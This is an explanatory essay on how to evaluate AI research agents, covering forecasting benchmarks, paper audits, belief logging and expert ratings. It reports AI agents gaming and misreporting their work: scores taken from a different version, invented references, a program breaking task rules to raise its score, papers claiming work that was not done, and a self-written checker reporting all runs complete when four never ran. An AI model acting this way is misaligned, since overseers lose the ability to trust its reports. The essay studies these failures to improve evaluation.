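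Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used public leaderboards to collect 11,488 pairs of research ideas. They trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to pick the more successful idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But they didn't split their main data by date, so the results may have been in the models' original training text. They added a separate test on papers from 2024 onwards, though the training text of a model released in 2025 could include some of those too.

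### Can a forecast come from memory?

Recent models can make useful forecasts of experimental results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for old competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site, with some meant to raise the score and others to lower it. They ran all the changes and analysed 269. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of those, whereas always predicting a decline would have been right at most about 57% of the time. Its estimates of how much the score would change were less accurate and accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

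Entrants in one competition had to predict which online requests for a free pizza had succeeded. One proposed change was to use a data column naming the giver, if known. Only a successful request has a giver, so an entry in that column almost gives the answer away. Opus correctly predicted a huge improvement. It may have worked this out from the column's name, or it may have read about the column in old discussions of the competition. Renaming the column wouldn't show which, because it would remove the information in the name and also make it harder for Opus to recall those discussions.

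An evaluator can learn more by changing what the model sees. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments from nine research settings. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank changes it had no results for, then measured the correlation between its ranking and the real one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In five settings, the correlation averaged 0.51 without past records and 0.77 with records of other experiments from the same setting. The improvement came from the records, because Opus had the same memory of its training text in both conditions.

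That comparison doesn't explain the first 0.51, which may combine recall and reasoning. A stricter test would also reverse the results in some of the records and check whether the forecasts changed to match.

Records from other settings can also mislead. Nanochat, a small open training project, already used an optimiser called Muon. A simple statistical method used records of similar changes in other settings to predict that a variant of Muon would improve Nanochat's score by 0.018 bits per byte. The variant made the score worse by 0.036. Opus, given a description of Nanochat but no records, had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035.

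It's also hard to judge a forecast without knowing how much results vary by chance. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so they couldn't say how well a perfect forecaster would have done. To estimate this in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made in training. On their scale, always predicting the previous score gave an error of 0.61, and chance alone accounted for an error of at least 0.21. Current models had closed about half of that gap.

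### Running the experiments that a model chooses

The main part of Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark tests how well a model chooses experiments. It has eight unpublished AI research tasks. The model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. Human experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent, and the researchers compared the two with this measure:

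compute multiplier = processor time the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ processor time the model needed

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the expert's processor time. The final score came from a holdout that neither the model nor the expert saw.

The tasks' solutions aren't online, but a model can still apply techniques it remembers from papers. The researchers had another Claude model compare 540 final submissions with the literature, and it found none with an entirely new component. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either. Of the 540 submissions, about 72% combined published methods, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% modified one. Remembering the literature is part of being a good researcher, and this benchmark isn't designed to separate it from reasoning about the results.

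The transcripts give some evidence about how well models interpret their results. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new seed, so it could easily have mistaken luck for progress. The tasks had an unusually clear measure of success. When the researchers withheld the scoring rule on four of them, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

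In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested whether an agent's own reading improves its forecasts. Agents built on six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, they set a threshold for success and gave the probability of reaching it. Other agents then attempted all 415, including those ranked last, so the results include failures. A fresh copy of each model also made forecasts, given only the original paper and the descriptions of the experiments.

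The proposing agents had an average Brier score of 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers succeeded. But they were only 0.006 better than the fresh copies, a difference that chance could easily explain, so their extra reading didn't measurably help. Kanke points out that the descriptions had to be detailed enough for another agent to follow, so they may have passed on most of what the first agent had learned.

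The agents also chose what would count as success. Four agents tested whether a model's own errors did more harm than random errors of the same size, and AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea. But the three agents that had set a threshold of 5 percentage points succeeded, while the one that had set it at 8 failed. An agent's success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how demanding its thresholds were.

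### Auditing a finished paper

A paper contains many claims to check, unlike a forecast, which has one outcome. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five AI systems about problems in computer systems, such as moving data cheaply between cloud servers. They reran each submitted program and compared its score with the score reported in the paper. They also looked for violations of the task's rules, searched academic databases for every reference, and had language models compare the method described in each paper with the code.

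| System | Score reproduced | Broke the rules | References that don't exist | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

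A system can do well on one check and badly on another. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores were reproducible, but a fifth of its references didn't exist because the model had written them from memory.

One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39 for a program that really scored 22.79. The higher number came from a different version that the system had run for comparison. Rerunning the program exposes this kind of error. It wouldn't reveal that a system had tried 200 versions and accurately reported the best score, because the best version would get the same score again on the same test. An evaluator also needs the other 199 results to correct for the number of trials, as finance researchers do.

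The table doesn't rank the systems fairly, because the same Google team built ScientistOne and the audit, and designed the system to meet the audit's standard. Most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations occurred because its design fit these tasks poorly. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed only because files were missing, so a failed rerun doesn't always mean that a claim is false. *FactReview* (2026) describes a sensible way to handle such cases. Its software is allowed to fix problems with file paths and missing packages but never to change the scientific logic, and it returns "Inconclusive" if the evidence is insufficient.

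The AI judges in the audit also made mistakes. One DeepScientist program raised its score by moving values into the wrong columns of a table, which broke the task's rules. Only two of five judges noticed, so the program passed. Such an audit covers only part of a paper. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports that a check of code names, settings, citations and reported numbers found no substantive mismatch, but warns that such a check doesn't replace checking each claim.

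### When an agent checks its own work

Agents often check their own papers before submitting them, but Kim, Geng and colleagues (2026) show in *Into the Unknown* that these checks can be unreliable. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, suggested unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. Of the 135, 90 didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done.

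A paper failed if it violated even one integrity condition, so the totals make the typical paper look worse than it was. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the individual conditions, but only 11 of its 15 papers passed. It also graded all the papers, including its own, which is a reason for some caution about its lead over the other agents.

The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch program listed them at only one. The model then wrote a checker that compared the finished runs with that list, not with the original plan. The checker reported "41/41" complete, although four planned experiments had never run. It could not detect experiments missing from the list, so its approval was no evidence that the plan had been carried out.

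To judge a paper like this, an evaluator needs the raw logs, a list of every run including the failures, and a rerun on a different machine. The logs show whether the reported numbers are real. The list shows how many attempts the agent chose from. The software that runs the experiments should keep this list, because an agent can leave runs out of its own account. A rerun with new seeds shows whether the result was luck. A plan dated before the first result also helps, because the agent then can't change the measure of success afterwards. The tasks asked for such records, but 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records.

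### Making an agent record its beliefs

Even complete logs may not show how a result changed the agent's confidence in a hypothesis. In the study of 25,000 agent runs, a model had to infer from the traces whether the agents had used their evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes software that has the agent record this as it works. For each hypothesis, the agent gives a probability, attaches any new evidence and gives a revised probability. The software keeps every entry and lets the agent call a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less.

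In one example, the agent lowered the probability of a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16 after a test. An evaluator can work out from these numbers how strong the agent took the evidence to be. The odds on the hypothesis fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent treated the result as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A specialist can then say whether the test was that informative.

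The researchers asked why a computer model of atoms ranks one crystal structure above another. Nobody knew the model's rankings before testing it, which limited what the AI agent could recall, though textbook chemistry still suggested explanations. The agent gave one textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. A similar agent without the protocol spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests but never recorded a change of belief.

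The obvious weakness is that the agent makes up the probabilities, so it could settle on a conclusion first and then write down numbers that lead to it. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported, so either the agent guessed well or it didn't test those hypotheses hard enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. If a merged hypothesis claims everything the earlier ones did, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them, and it's easy to check in the record whether the agent kept to that limit.

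An evaluator could check whether the evidence changed the agent's belief by reversing one test result and having the agent redo the update. The evaluator can use the record to find where to make the change.

### Judging ideas that nobody has tested

Some ideas would take years to test, so evaluators ask experts to judge them instead. In the largest such study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 language models each preprint's background and central puzzle, but not its hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. More than 5,000 of the scientists gave usable ratings of how novel, feasible and likely to be true the models' ideas were, and of whether they would pursue them.

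To limit recall, the researchers removed any background text that hinted at the authors' own hypotheses. They also left out the main preprint server for computing and mathematics, because its papers are a standard part of training text.

The models rarely proposed that something has no effect. Human authors proposed such a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so much less often. When the authors had proposed one, no model did in 90.6% of cases. One likely reason is that scientists publish positive findings more readily, so the training text contains few findings of no effect. A model can therefore take on a bias of the literature without repeating any particular claim from it. Searching the training text for matching sentences wouldn't reveal this bias, because it lies in what the models leave out.

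Evaluators also can't simply replace the experts with AI judges. The judges' ratings correlated with the authors' ratings at 0.35 at most, mainly because the judges rated almost everything as fairly good. They also rated the models' ideas as more novel than the authors' own. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' ideas an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' ideas 4.36. These are older judges, and newer ones may do better. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the experts' ratings predicted those ratings better, but it learned what experts like, which may differ from what is true.

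The experts were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, and they cared more about whether an idea was probable than whether it was novel. A model that repeats a field's accepted view may therefore get good ratings for probability. Experts can identify a foolish or impractical idea, but their judgement is a poor test of whether a model can depart from the consensus and be right.

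Ratings can also change once someone tries the idea. According to Kanke, experts in the earlier project that supplied the forecasting test's 35 unpublished ideas rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

On some questions even experts agree only after discussion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals was better. They let the researchers talk through disagreements and kept only judgements made with strong confidence. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that a human researcher would agree with the panel 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The discussion may have corrected careless mistakes, but it also made the judgements less independent, so the panel members' agreement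 with each other is weaker evidence that they were right.

A philosophical argument may never have an experimental outcome, but an evaluator can still change the evidence, in a sense, by replacing a premise with its opposite and asking the model for its conclusion again. If the conclusion depended on that premise but stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the argument. This test works well for a short deduction, where the evaluator can work out in advance what should change. It works less well for most philosophical arguments, because they combine several loosely connected reasons and the conclusion may still be reasonable without one of them.

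### Checking a claim that a training method helps

Suppose an agent reports that a small language model learns maths better if the training problems go from easy to hard. The model averages 61.0% on a test when trained on the problems in random order, and scores 63.5% when trained on the sorted problems. The agent has written a paper and supplied its code and logs.

The evaluator could start by describing the experiment, without its results, to a fresh copy of the agent's model. If the copy also predicts a gain of two or three points, the agent could have written its conclusion from memory. That is quite likely here, because researchers have published on this idea for years as curriculum learning. The evaluator should also read the agent's search history. If the agent opened a paper reporting a similar gain, the evaluator can block that paper and have the agent write its conclusion again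 from the logs.

Neither step shows whether the agent used its own results. To check this, the evaluator can swap the two sets of scores in the logs, so that random order appears better, and ask again. An agent that follows the evidence should now report that sorting hurts, or at least point out that the logs contradict what it expected. As a control, the evaluator can rename the files without changing the scores, which shouldn't affect the conclusion. This applies the evidence-grounded accuracy test to a single claim.

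The evaluator must also read the code. Training software often shuffles its data by default, so the program may have sorted the problems and then shuffled them. The logs would be genuine and the agent would have read them correctly, but the experiment wouldn't have tested the effect of sorting.

Suppose the full list of runs shows that the agent tried 20 ways of sorting the problems and reported the best. Scores from otherwise identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, so a single useless method would have about a 0.6% chance of reaching 63.5%. With 20 useless methods, the chance that at least one reaches that score is about 12%, so the reported gain is much weaker evidence than it seemed.

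The evaluator can test this by training the model ten times with the chosen method and ten times in random order, using new seeds. An average gain of 1.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors from zero, would be good evidence that the method helps, though by only about half as much as the agent reported.

Even after these checks, the evaluator wouldn't know why the method works. Easy problems tend to be short, so the benefit might come from ordering the problems by length rather than by difficulty. The swapped logs would show that the agent followed the evidence this time, but it might not do so when a result contradicts something it remembers more strongly. The checks also wouldn't show whether the gain carries over to other subjects or to a model a thousand times larger. To test the larger model, someone would have to train it, and they probably couldn't afford to do that twenty times.
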